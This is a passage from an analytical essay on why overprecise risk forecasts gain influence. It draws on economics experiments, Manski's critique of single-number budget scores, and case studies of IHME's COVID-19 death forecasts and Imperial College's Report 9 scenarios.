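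The wording of a forecast also matters. In another of Van Zant's experiments, with 362 people, advisers inflated their confidence when they had to state the chance that they could "accurately tell you" where a stock would end up, but not significantly when they stated the chance of the event itself. Most published risk estimates take the second form, so these experiments may exaggerate how much an audience leads risk modellers to inflate their confidence.

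### Honest modellers who are too sure

An overprecise forecast can win a contest even if every forecaster is honest. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) analyses an auction for an asset whose value depends on how well its owner can predict some quantity. All the bidders see the same data, reason correctly from their assumptions and bid what they think the asset is worth to them. They differ only in which variables they believe matter, and the bidder who expects the smallest error from her own model wins.

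That expected error has two parts. One is the scatter that the model leaves unexplained, and the other is uncertainty about the model's coefficients, the numbers that say how strongly each variable affects the outcome. In a simple case with unrelated variables, evenly spread over the data,

**expected squared error = unexplained scatter × (1 + number of variables / number of observations)**

Suppose ten variables affect the outcome. Modeller A uses one of them and modeller B uses all ten. The true scatter around B's model has a variance of 1, but the scatter around A's has a variance of 2 because she leaves out nine variables. Both modellers start by assuming a variance of 1, and 20 observations are too few to change their minds.

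| Squared error | A (one variable) | B (ten variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by the modeller after 20 observations | 1 × (1 + 1/20) = 1.05 | 1 × (1 + 10/20) = 1.50 |
| Actual average after 20 observations | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Expected by the modeller after 1,000 observations | 2 × (1 + 1/1,000) ≈ 2.00 | 1 × (1 + 10/1,000) = 1.01 |

After 20 observations, A is surer of her model and wins, although B's forecasts are better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, A's 95% intervals cover only about 84% of outcomes, an overconfidence factor of about 3. Her confidence is sincere, because she has only one coefficient to estimate, has estimated it well, and hasn't yet seen enough data to notice how much her model leaves out. After 1,000 observations, the poor fit is obvious to her, and B wins.

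Montiel Olea and colleagues prove versions of this result under particular assumptions about what the bidders believe beforehand. With a single observation, a bidder with a one-variable model always wins. They also simulated 63 bidders, each using a different combination of six variables, five of which mattered. Small, incorrect models won when data were scarce, and the correct model won more often as the data grew, though a model that included the irrelevant sixth variable still won some of the time. But if bidders are certain from the start how large the scatter is, more data does not help, because some simpler model always leaves its owner more confident than the full model does.

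The theory assumes that all bidders are equally confident before they see any data. Without that assumption, a bidder could win in a more obvious way, by being certain of her model from the start and so always making the highest possible bid.

The result implies that narrow forecasts can gain influence even if forecasters do not adapt to their users. When data are scarce, as they are early in an epidemic or for an event that has never happened, users who pick the most confident modeller will tend to pick models that leave too much out. The theory does not show that officials choose this way. The simpler model is also not always the worse choice, because a large model fitted to very few observations can forecast badly even if it includes all the right variables.

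### Why officials ask for a single number

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that researchers reach by making stronger assumptions than they can defend. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed laws would cost the US government. In March 2010, the CBO wrote to the Speaker of the House that the health care reform known as Obamacare would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski (2011) points out in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* that the 25-page letter expressed no uncertainty about this figure. Newspapers largely reported the figure as fact.

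The $138 billion was a small difference between much larger sums. The New York Times put the cost of the new insurance coverage alone at $940 billion, so if coverage had cost 15% more than expected and nothing else had changed, there would have been no saving. For the decade after 2019, the same letter gave the saving only as a "broad range", between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. The CBO's director explained that the uncertainties over a longer period were too great for yearly projections. Manski replies that uncertainty does not suddenly begin in the eleventh year. He thinks the director gave a single number for the first ten years because ten-year scores have a formal role in the congressional budget process and he felt bound by the custom of presenting them that way.

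Economists who defend giving a single number say their clients insist on it. Manski recalls a colleague telling him in 1988, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." A former director of the Congressional Budget Office told him that Congress would be highly displeased if official scores came with expressions of uncertainty. President Lyndon Johnson is also said to have rejected an economist's forecast with the words "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number," though the story may be apocryphal.

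This is evidence of what analysts believe officials want, which may differ from what officials would accept. Manski says the discussion of incentives rests on offhand remarks and that nobody had analysed it properly. He sees no reason to think policy makers are worse at handling probabilities than ordinary people, most of whom give sensible answers when researchers ask them for probabilities. Some official bodies already publish their uncertainty. The Bank of England presents its growth forecasts as a fan of possible paths, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change pays close attention to uncertainty in its reports. Manski suggests the CBO could do something similar by giving a low and a high score for each bill.

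Also, no rival forecaster offering an honest range lost out to the CBO's budget scores. Congress used the CBO's figure because supplying it is the CBO's job, and would probably have used a range if the rules had called for one. The example shows that an official process can require false precision, but not that precision made the CBO influential.

Scientific habits may add to the pressure for narrow forecasts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticises the common practice of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and would rather researchers report predictions under all the plausible hypotheses. Choosing one hypothesis yields a single figure but hides how different that figure would be under the others.

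In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) offers a different explanation of official demand. He argues that quantification matters most where elites have little power, people are suspicious of private deals and trust is scarce. An unelected official who relies on her own judgment risks being accused of bias or favouritism, but if she follows a calculation, she can say that anyone else would have reached the same result. On this view, officials can use a number to defend a decision even if they doubt that the number is accurate.

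Porter's cases include actuaries, accountants and the engineers who judged public works in France and the United States. Many of them did not want rigid rules. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, Porter says that such experts would have made adjustments and exceptions if left to themselves, but felt they had to follow the rules because sceptical outsiders were watching. The American accountant Walter Wilcox, a critic of standard rules, warned in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy" (quoted from Porter's book in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers*, 2024). Porter contrasts these professions with high-energy physicists, who trust one another enough to rely more on personal judgment.

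This explains why officials prefer figures to judgment, but not why they would prefer a narrow range to a wide one, since a range calculated by a fixed formula is as impersonal as a single number. But deciding how much to widen the range in case the model is wrong takes judgment, which an official under suspicion has good reason to avoid. Distrust may therefore favour narrow ranges even among people who don't prefer them.

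### When confidence goes with accuracy

Competition can also favour competent people. If those who are likely to be wrong feel less sure, they may bid less, speak less or stay out, leaving fewer errors. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* with 2,153 people and 15 tasks that people often get wrong. Participants solved a problem and then, depending on their group, bet on their answer, bid for a bonus that depended on it, or chose how strongly to vote for it in a ten-person committee.

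On average, people who had solved the problem correctly bet, bid and voted more strongly, so the results of these contests were less biased than the participants were. But the effect varied by task. Some errors shrank a lot, neglect of base rates (how common something is in general) barely changed, and the winner's curse (the tendency of auction winners to overpay) got worse.

The correlation between confidence and performance ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 across tasks, and it strongly predicted how much error the contests removed. Average overconfidence mattered much less. A contest that rewards confidence will favour better answers even if everyone is overconfident, as long as the people who are right are more confident than the people who are wrong. Enke and colleagues asked a group of experts to predict the results, and the experts overestimated how much error the contests would remove.

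The same reasoning applies to models. Even if all the available ranges are too narrow, an official who picks the narrowest may still get the best available forecast, provided that narrower ranges come with smaller errors. This was not true of the COVID-19 models. Whether it is true of other kinds of forecast is an open question, but anyone with a set of past forecasts could check.

Filtering may be weaker among risk modellers than in the experiments, where Enke's participants lost money or influence over their own payoff if they backed a wrong answer. A modeller whose forecast fails may lose some reputation, but most of the harm falls on other people, so she has less reason to hold back when she is unsure.

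### Other routes to influence, and the cases nobody studies

A precise model may become influential for reasons unrelated to its precision. It may be the first one available, and officials who have built their plans around it may keep it when a better one arrives late, as the better calibrated COVID-19 model did. The precise model may also give figures for each state or city, which a hospital planner needs more than a narrow national range. It may come from an institution that officials already trust or have to consult, or it may support what they already wanted to do. *The Expert and the Charlatan*, by Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, studies a related kind of economic adviser, who conforms to commonly held beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Such an adviser could attract a following without seeming especially sure.

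Another problem is that people tend to hear about overprecise models only after they fail. Suppose officials adopt 40 models without regard to precision, 20 with narrow ranges and 20 with wide ones. Six of the narrow models and one of the wide ones later fail embarrassingly. If only such failures lead to inquiries, six of the seven famous failures will involve narrow ranges, and officials will seem to have favoured them. Precise models that worked, or that officials ignored, attract no inquiry. A famous failure can still show how one model gained influence, but a collection of failures can't show that precision generally helps. To test that, researchers would have to start with all the models available when officials made a decision and see which ones they used.

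The explanations are compatible, and several of them fit a model that was early, local and narrow. But they lead to different predictions about which models officials choose and when they abandon them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users favour precision | Among models available at the same time from similar institutions, officials choose the narrower one, even if its record is no better | A model keeps its users after its makers widen the ranges |
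| Precise models are better | In scored comparisons, narrower ranges go with smaller errors | Width and error show no relation |
| Timing | Officials keep the first usable model after better ones appear, whatever its ranges | They switch quickly to a later model that is no narrower |
| Local detail | Officials choose models with figures for their own area, even if the ranges are wide | They prefer a narrow national figure to a wider local one |
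| Institutional standing | Officials use the usual body's figure, whether it is a point or a range | A little-known group displaces that body with a narrower forecast |
| Agreement with the user | Officials cite a figure after deciding, and drop it when an update is unwelcome | They change course because of a figure they did not want |
| Selected cases | The link between precision and influence disappears once successes and ignored models count too | The link remains in a full list of available models |

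## Intervals that were too narrow: the IHME forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

IHME released its first forecasts of COVID-19 deaths on 26 March 2020, and within a week they had come up at White House briefings. The forecasts were early, covered every state and gave exact figures, and any of these could explain their influence. Later events help to separate these explanations. IHME widened its intervals sharply in early April and narrowed them again in May, and a better calibrated rival appeared between the two changes.

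### A bell curve in place of an epidemic

Most epidemiologists simulate an epidemic by dividing the population into groups, such as people who can catch the virus, people who have it and people who have recovered, and calculating how quickly people move between them. IHME's researchers had reasons to avoid this method. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that such models generally implied millions of deaths unless governments intervened, and that most could not predict when deaths would peak. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, case counts were also unreliable because tests were scarce, so IHME worked from reported deaths.

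IHME assumed that cumulative deaths in every place would follow the same S-shaped curve:

**deaths up to day t = (p / 2) × [1 + erf(α × (t − β))]**

Here erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, p is the final death toll, β is the day daily deaths peak, and α sets how quickly deaths rise and fall. Daily deaths form a bell curve around day β.

To estimate these numbers for an American state, IHME combined the state's own deaths with the death curves of places the virus had reached earlier. The most complete curve came from Hubei, the Chinese province that includes Wuhan. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, called relying on Hubei's curve optimistic, because China had imposed restrictions after only 17 deaths and they were tighter than those in other countries.

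A bell curve falls as fast as it rises. Suppose that 20 days before the peak, a state has 100 deaths a day and the number is doubling every three days. On a bell curve, deaths reach about 1,000 a day at the peak and return to 100 a day 20 days later. After another 20 days, the curve predicts one death every ten days. A bell curve can't show deaths leveling off or rising again, as they can in a real epidemic when people relax. A curve fitted before the peak may also underestimate total deaths. Drew Tyre's blog post *COVID-19* reports that when he tried similar curves, most flattened off too quickly.

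The same assumption makes the intervals narrow after the peak. Suppose the forecaster thinks the peak in this state could be twice as high as expected and come five days later. On the expected peak day, the expected curve gives about 1,000 deaths and the alternative gives about 1,750. Forty days later they give 0.1 and 1.7. Every curve in the family ends near zero, so a forecaster who is very unsure about next month will seem almost certain about the month after.

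IHME's first release predicted that daily deaths in the United States would fall below ten between 31 May and 6 June, a one-week window for an event more than two months away. The country recorded roughly 600 deaths a day in June. *Wrong but Useful* (Holmdahl and Buckee, 2020) points out that uncertainty should grow as a forecast looks further ahead, because what happens in a month depends on what happens before then. It also warns that published intervals usually show only one kind of uncertainty. IHME's intervals allowed for error in the height, timing and pace of a bell curve, but not for the possibility that deaths would follow a different shape.

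### How officials used the forecasts

Nautilus' *Be wary of a model that shows a decline in COVID-19 deaths* (2020) summarised IHME's forecast for 15 April as 2,271 American deaths and shortages of 61,509 hospital beds and 26,753 ventilators. These figures looked exact, but a few days earlier IHME's 95% interval for the bed shortage had run from 7,977 to 251,059.

On 29 March, Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus task force coordinator, told reporters that her team had reviewed 12 models and then built its own estimate from reported cases. She said IHME had been working in parallel and "ended up at the same numbers" (White House, 2020). At the same briefing, President Trump extended the national distancing guidelines to 30 April. Two days later, Birx presented a projection of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with strict distancing (Axios, 2020). Michigan Public (2020) singled out IHME's model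 among those behind the official figures.

If Birx's account is right, the White House had made its own estimate before it knew about IHME's, so the forecast may only have strengthened a decision officials were already reaching. Trump dwelt much more on the 2.2 million deaths that other models projected if the country did nothing. The official projection was also a wide range, which does not fit the idea that officials will accept only a single number.

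The forecasts remained influential, though. On 8 April, CNN's *The Situation Room* (2020) reported that "a White House model" now predicted 60,000 deaths, down from 80,000. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* reported that the administration was using IHME's projections later that month to decide how and when to reopen the country. Quartz's *What the IHME COVID-19 model can and can’t tell the US* described IHME's 17 April update, which included periods when states could ease some restrictions.

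The evidence is clearer on why officials in Hawaii used the model. They had to decide whether to prepare hotel rooms or a convention centre for patients, either of which would be expensive. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* reports that they turned to IHME because they had no other guidance or tools, and few or no epidemiologists to advise them. Hawaii had fewer than five deaths at the time, so IHME's forecast for the state used very little Hawaiian data and applied an average ratio of hospital patients to deaths from seven harder-hit places.

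### Revisions to the death toll

IHME's projections changed often. On 27 March it projected 10,243 deaths in New York, and three days later it projected 15,546. Its projected national total fell from 81,114 in late March to about 60,000 on 8 April, then rose to 68,000 the following week. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. On 4 May, IHME (2020) raised its projection to nearly 135,000, citing increased travel and the easing of restrictions in 31 states. By then it had combined its curve with a model of disease transmission, as it explains in *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled*.

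Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, told reporters in April that the changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". This was true for New York, where the first range was 5,167 to 26,444. The national ranges were also wide, at 38,242 to 162,106 in late March and 30,188 to 175,965 in mid-April. About 155,000 Americans had died by early August, so both ranges included the actual toll, even though the headline figures were only about half of it. Officials and journalists who repeated "60,000" left out the range, which showed that deaths could be much higher.

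A reader commenting on *Hey! Let’s check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compared successive forecasts for the ten European countries with the worst outlook. For two of them, the range for deaths by the end of May did not overlap with the range forecast a week earlier.

### How often the daily intervals missed

There are too few national totals to measure calibration, but IHME also forecast each state's daily deaths. Marchant and colleagues compared these forecasts with the deaths reported by Johns Hopkins University. The table shows the results for one-day-ahead forecasts and the overconfidence factor, calculated from their figures as the actual miss rate divided by the expected 5%.

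| Date | States inside the 95% interval | Deaths below the interval | Deaths above the interval | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% | 14.6 |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% | 13.4 |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% | 15.2 |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% | 10.2 |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% | 5.2 |
| 13 April | 84% | 14% | 2% | 3.2 |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% | 1.2 |
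| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% | 11.0 |

By late April, the intervals were close to their stated coverage because they had become much wider. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the best guesses and some evidence that they got worse. The May version narrowed the intervals again, and coverage fell to 45% on 2 May, 33% on 3 May and 23% on 4 May. This time IHME mostly predicted too many deaths.

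The blog's readers reasonably objected that the daily counts were very noisy. Some states reported deaths late and in batches, so a smooth forecast could be too high one day and too low the next. The table fits this explanation, since most misses on 30 March were overpredictions and most on 31 March were underpredictions. This pattern also means that the misses in different states were not independent. The noise explains why the intervals failed, but they were still miscalibrated, because an interval for the next day's reported deaths has to allow for noise in the reporting.

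Some of the intervals may have been too narrow to cover even random variation in the number of deaths. One reader found days in IHME's files with a range of 129 to 131 deaths, though he did not say whether these were forecasts or days already past. Even if a forecaster knew that the expected number was exactly 130, the actual number would typically differ from it by about √130, or 11, assuming deaths occur independently. It would fall between 129 and 131 only about 10% of the time. A calibrated 95% interval would run from about 108 to 152.

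Leaving out daily noise would also explain why IHME's coverage for 1 April fell as the date approached, even though forecasts usually get better at shorter range. Coverage was 43% three days in advance, 37% two days in advance and only 24% the day before. The intervals were wider for forecasts made further ahead because uncertainty about the curve was greater, but the noise was just as large one day ahead as three.

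Many of the misses were small. A reader in Montana pointed out that his state had four deaths on a day when the upper limit was probably two or three, a difference that would hardly have affected planning. The errors in the intensive care forecasts were more serious. In *A Case Study in Model Failure*, Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) found that every forecast IHME made between 25 and 31 March of the number of intensive care beds New York would need on 1 April was too high. The intervals missed the true number even though they were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. By late April the forecasts were too low, and IHME was predicting that New York would need no intensive care beds by mid-May.

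Overestimates like these can be harmful. Chin and colleagues describe how New York, expecting to run out of hospital beds, discharged over 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes. But the state issued the directive for these discharges on 25 March, the day before IHME released its forecasts, so the fear of a shortage must have had other sources too.

### Was it a forecast at all?

Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that critics misread the early April model, which he says gave a conditional projection, a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held. Schroeder is a philosopher who was once a visiting fellow at IHME and has written with its director, Christopher Murray. The heading on IHME's website read "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Full social distancing meant stay-at-home orders, closed schools and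 businesses, and severe limits on travel. IHME assumed that any state without these measures would adopt them within seven days.

The model assumed two months of strict measures, which much of the country never adopted. Schroeder therefore concludes that the 107,000 deaths by the end of May can't prove the projection of 60,000 wrong, just as a projection titled "assuming Trump wins re-election" would not be proved wrong if he lost. On this reading, 60,000 was close to a best case, and the public should have found it much more alarming. The White House also misused the figure by citing it in support of a shorter and looser extension than the model assumed.

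Schroeder acknowledges that IHME's own statements are evidence against this interpretation. When critics attacked the model, Murray replied, "We were willing to make a forecast," and said he was surprised that most states had not imposed the measures. In the University of Washington's launch notice, he said he hoped "these forecasts" would help hospital leaders. IHME's April paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), said planners needed "forecasts of the most likely trajectory". A hospital ordering ventilators needs to know how many patients will actually come, even if some governors don't act as the model assumes.

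Even if Schroeder is right about the totals, his defence doesn't excuse forecasts that were wrong just one day ahead. Lauren Ancel Meyers, who led a rival modelling group, estimated in UT Austin's *New model forecasts 9 states likely to see peak in COVID-19 deaths* (2020) that people were at risk of death three to four weeks after infection on average. Most people who died on 31 March had therefore caught the virus by about 10 March, so a governor's action or inaction on 30 March could not have made the next day's forecast wrong. Schroeder does not claim otherwise, and he accepts that there may be other grounds for criticising the model.

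The time between infection and death also weakens his defence of the 60,000 figure. IHME published the figure around 8 April, and deaths in the country passed it before the end of the month. Most people who died by then had caught the virus by about 9 April, so a failure to distance later in April explains little of the error. Some of the error may come from a change in counting, since New York City began reporting probable COVID-19 deaths in mid-April and had 3,778 of them by the 13th. The defence is stronger for deaths in late May, because many of those people were infected after the forecast.

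IHME later made the conditions much harder to miss. In June, *New IHME COVID-19 Model Projects Nearly 180,000 US Deaths* (2020) projected 179,106 deaths by 1 October, or 146,047 if at least 95% of people wore masks in public. Giving both figures let readers see that the outcome depended on whether people chose to wear masks.

### Precision or timing

Chin and colleagues compared four models that gave daily forecasts with intervals for New York state up to 5 June. The models came from IHME, the independent modeller Youyang Gu, the University of Texas and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

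| Model | First forecast | Daily deaths outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | 25 March | 45.7% for forecasts made in March, 26.0% from 3 April to 3 May, 47.4% from 4 May |
| Youyang Gu | 2 April | 31.1% overall |
| University of Texas | 14 April | 14.6% one day ahead, 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos | 16 April | 40.0% one day ahead, 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

The Los Alamos model had the best coverage for forecasts five to fourteen days ahead, although it did badly on next-day deaths. Its first forecast came out eleven days after the last state locked down, on the day Trump announced his plan for reopening. In late March, IHME's was the only one of these four models that a governor could have used, so its adoption is not evidence that officials preferred narrow intervals to ones that reflected the real uncertainty.

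The changes in April are a better test of whether officials valued IHME's model for its narrow intervals. If they had, they should have lost interest when the intervals widened. In New York, the new intervals ran from roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day. Yet CNN was still calling it a White House model on 8 April, and the administration was reportedly still using it a week later. The model also stayed influential after its forecasts missed, even though anyone could compare a forecast with the next day's deaths and the coverage results were public by 14 April. Timing explains this better than precision does, since IHME's model was the one officials already had.

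Exact headline figures are harder to rule out as a reason for the model's influence, because IHME kept publishing them while its intervals widened. Jewell and colleagues warned that the model's "appearance of certainty" was seductive when people badly wanted to know what would happen next. They suggested that the graphs show only the range, because the central line implied more precision than the model could offer. But IHME was also an established institution that often worked with governments, and it gave every state its own peak date. Nobody offered officials an equally early and detailed forecast without an exact central figure, so we can't tell from this case how much that figure mattered.

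### Combining many models

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts in a common format in April 2020, which made it possible to compare models week by week. IHME's first overconfidence factors of 10 to 15 were worse than the 3 to 10 that Picard and Osthus found typical of later models, although IHME's were for next-day deaths, which are noisier than the weekly totals in their comparison. Most of IHME's later competitors were overprecise too, so overprecision alone can't explain IHME's prominence.

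The hub also published an ensemble, a single forecast made by combining the others. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecast of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Only about two thirds of the 27 individual models in the comparison were more accurate than a simple baseline.

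How much combining forecasts reduces overprecision depends on the method. Suppose three models predict 900, 1,200 and 1,500 deaths next week, each with a 95% interval of 200 deaths either way. If a forecaster treats each model as equally likely to be right and pools their probabilities, the combined interval runs from about 750 to 1,650, because it includes the disagreement between the models. If she averages their upper and lower limits instead, she gets 1,000 to 1,400, which is no wider than any one model's interval. The hub at first averaged the limits and later took their median. Both methods reduce the effect of a single bad model, but they can't correct an error that most of the models share.

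## Scenarios read as forecasts: Imperial College's Report 9 and RCP8.5

Schroeder defended IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths by arguing that it assumed strict distancing. IHME's own statements weaken that defence, but the principle behind it is sound and applies more clearly to two other projections. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated how many people would die of COVID-19 if nobody did anything to stop it. Climate researchers have for over a decade used RCP8.5, a pathway that describes a century of very high greenhouse gas emissions. Critics have treated both as failed forecasts.

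### What a failed condition proves

Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse if a 60-tonne lorry crosses it, and the council then bans heavy lorries. Her warning was a conditional projection, and no such lorry ever crossed, so the bridge's survival is no evidence against it. Anyone checking her calibration has to leave the warning out, because it was neither a hit nor a miss.

Such a projection becomes a false forecast when somebody quotes it without the condition. Suppose an epidemiologist thinks there is a 90% chance that more than 400,000 people will die if nobody changes their behaviour. She also thinks there is only a 2% chance that nobody will, and that otherwise the chance of so many deaths is 1%. Her overall probability is

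**0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.028**

or about 3%. A newspaper that reports a 90% chance of 400,000 deaths has made her forecast about 30 times more alarming without changing any of her numbers. The average estimate of 21.5% in Saeri's survey of AI experts invites the same mistake, because the question assumed that governments and organisations would carry on as they are.

Conditions can also protect bad work, because a modeller whose condition never comes true can publish an absurdly narrow range and never be proved wrong. But some parts of her projection can still be checked. Later measurements may show whether her inputs were right, and if she modelled several policies, one of them may resemble what the government did.

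What a modeller counts as a condition also matters, because she can never be wrong if she can call every wrong assumption a failed condition. A minister can decide whether schools close, but "if people cut their contacts by 75%" is partly a prediction of how they will respond to the minister's orders.

### Report 9 and its scenarios

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) simulated the populations of Great Britain and the United States person by person. Each simulated person lived in a household and could catch the virus there, at school, at work or elsewhere in the community. The report assumed an R0 of 2.4, meaning that an infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

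In Report 9's scenario with no controls and no change in behaviour, the virus would infect 81% of both populations and kill about 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Ferguson and colleagues called this case "unlikely". They thought many people would change their behaviour even if governments did nothing.

They also modelled several policies. The table gives their results for Britain.

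| What happens in Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 510,000 |
| For three months, sick people isolate and their households quarantine; over-70s keep their distance for four | About 250,000 |
| Over two years, sick people isolate and their households quarantine, and everyone keeps their distance whenever intensive care cases rise | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same, but schools and universities also close whenever cases rise | 8,700 to 39,000 |

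The ranges in the last two rows show the effect of starting distancing earlier or later, so they are not prediction intervals. For the United States, the model gave 1.1 to 1.2 million deaths under the second policy. The largest British figure is almost 60 times the smallest, although all come from the same model. A death toll quoted from Report 9 therefore means very little unless the policy is also stated.

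The figure of 510,000 deaths was also falsely precise, even as a conditional estimate. The 95% interval for the fatality rate ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths rise in proportion to the fatality rate, this alone implies a range of roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues gave the interval for the fatality rate in a table caption but gave none for their headline death figure. They did show how the toll varied with R0, from 410,000 deaths if each infected person infects two others to 550,000 if each infects 2.6.

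### How the two governments used the figures

Britain introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March, the day Report 9 came out, and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policy in the preceding weeks. On its page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, the government called it the best assessment of the evidence at the time.

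But the journalists Grey and MacAskill reported that the government's committee of pandemic modellers had already warned on 2 March, two weeks before Report 9, of more than 500,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues write that the new information was about intensive care. Data from Italy and Britain had led them to double their estimate of how many patients would need it, and the health service had become more certain of how many it could treat. Even the best three-month policy would have required at least eight times as many intensive care beds as Britain could provide. They concluded "in the last few days" that merely slowing the epidemic was not feasible.

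If this account is right, the government changed course because a comparison of policies showed that the existing plan would overwhelm hospitals. The exact figure for doing nothing had been available for two weeks and had not changed the plan. That figure may still have helped ministers justify the lockdown to the public.

When President Trump cited the 2.2 million deaths in support of longer distancing in the United States, he kept the condition that nothing was done to slow the epidemic. But almost any policy looks successful compared with that figure, because nearly every realistic outcome would involve fewer deaths. The comparison also credits the government with precautions that people would have taken anyway. To estimate what the distancing guidelines achieved, officials would have needed a scenario in which people reacted to the epidemic without any guidelines.

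### Did Report 9 fail?

The UK had recorded about 230,000 deaths linked to COVID-19 by November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025). Report 9's estimate of 510,000 was for a country without lockdowns, voluntary precautions or vaccines, so the lower toll is not evidence that the estimate was wrong. A forecast of 510,000 would have been more than twice the recorded number.

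Later estimates of the inputs do not suggest that Report 9 exaggerated the danger either. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a different model to deaths, hospital records and blood tests in England. They estimated R0 at 2.8 (95% interval 2.5 to 3.3), above the highest value in Report 9, and the fatality rate at the start of the first wave at 1.0%, slightly above Report 9's. Ferguson and several other members of the Report 9 team worked on this paper, so it is not fully independent evidence, but they had far more data by then. Ferguson also told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020, which he said was within the range that Report 9 had explored.

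The scenarios with restrictions are a better test, since Britain did impose restrictions. Report 9 projected between 5,600 and 51,000 deaths in Britain over two years if all the measures were used, depending on R0 and on when distancing started and stopped. Knock and colleagues estimated that 48,600 people had died in England alone by 1 July 2020, which is near the top of that range. The comparison is rough because Britain's measures differed from the simulated ones in timing and strictness. Still, it makes Report 9 look too optimistic, whereas critics usually say it was too pessimistic.

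In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) tested how much the results from the published version of the code behind Report 9 depended on its inputs. They found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of the 940 input parameters, and that the code magnified uncertainty about those 19 by up to 300%.

Exponential growth explains much of this sensitivity. If infections double every five days, one infection leads to about 250 after 40 days. Shortening the doubling time by 20%, to four days, raises that to about 1,000, roughly four times as many.

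According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), half of the variation came from just three inputs: the disease's latency period, how long infected people took to isolate, and how well social distancing worked. The first is biological, but the other two depend on behaviour and can change with government policy.

Report 9's conditions are hard to separate from its predictions. Report 9 assumed that distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, and that half of households would comply with quarantine. A minister could order distancing and quarantine but could not guarantee those effects. If she ordered every measure in the scenario and people complied less than expected, the modellers could not fairly say that their conditions had not been met.

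Edeling and colleagues also found that the code fitted observed data badly, with "substantial bias" that uncertainty about the inputs could not explain. The simulation's structure and the choice of scenarios also mattered. An interval based only on uncertain inputs would therefore still have been too narrow. This is a better criticism of the Imperial model than the complaint that the projected half a million deaths did not occur.

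### Why ministers confused scenarios with forecasts

The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic found that ministers often mistook scenarios for forecasts. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from scenarios of what would happen if governments took a particular course. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that scenarios "were not meant to be predictions" but that people often interpreted them that way.

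The clearest example comes from autumn 2020, when the government publicly used modellers' "reasonable worst case" to help justify a second lockdown. This scenario described the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, so it no longer applied once the lockdown began. When the worst case did not occur, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction. Ferguson told the inquiry that critics had portrayed them as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

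A warning that persuades people to act will usually look wrong afterwards if nobody remembers its condition. But any modeller who overstated a danger could also say that people had listened, so this defence needs separate evidence that behaviour changed enough to explain the difference between the warning and the outcome. There is some evidence of this for the first British lockdown. Knock and colleagues estimated that by mid-April each infected person in England was infecting only 0.68 others, down from 2.8 at the start.

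Some of the confusion came from a lack of technical training. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Officials also wanted something simpler than a set of scenarios. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group, said that explaining uncertainty went against the usual style of advice, in which "a single best prediction is often preferred". Manski's economists said much the same about their clients, but Morris was advising ministers during an emergency.

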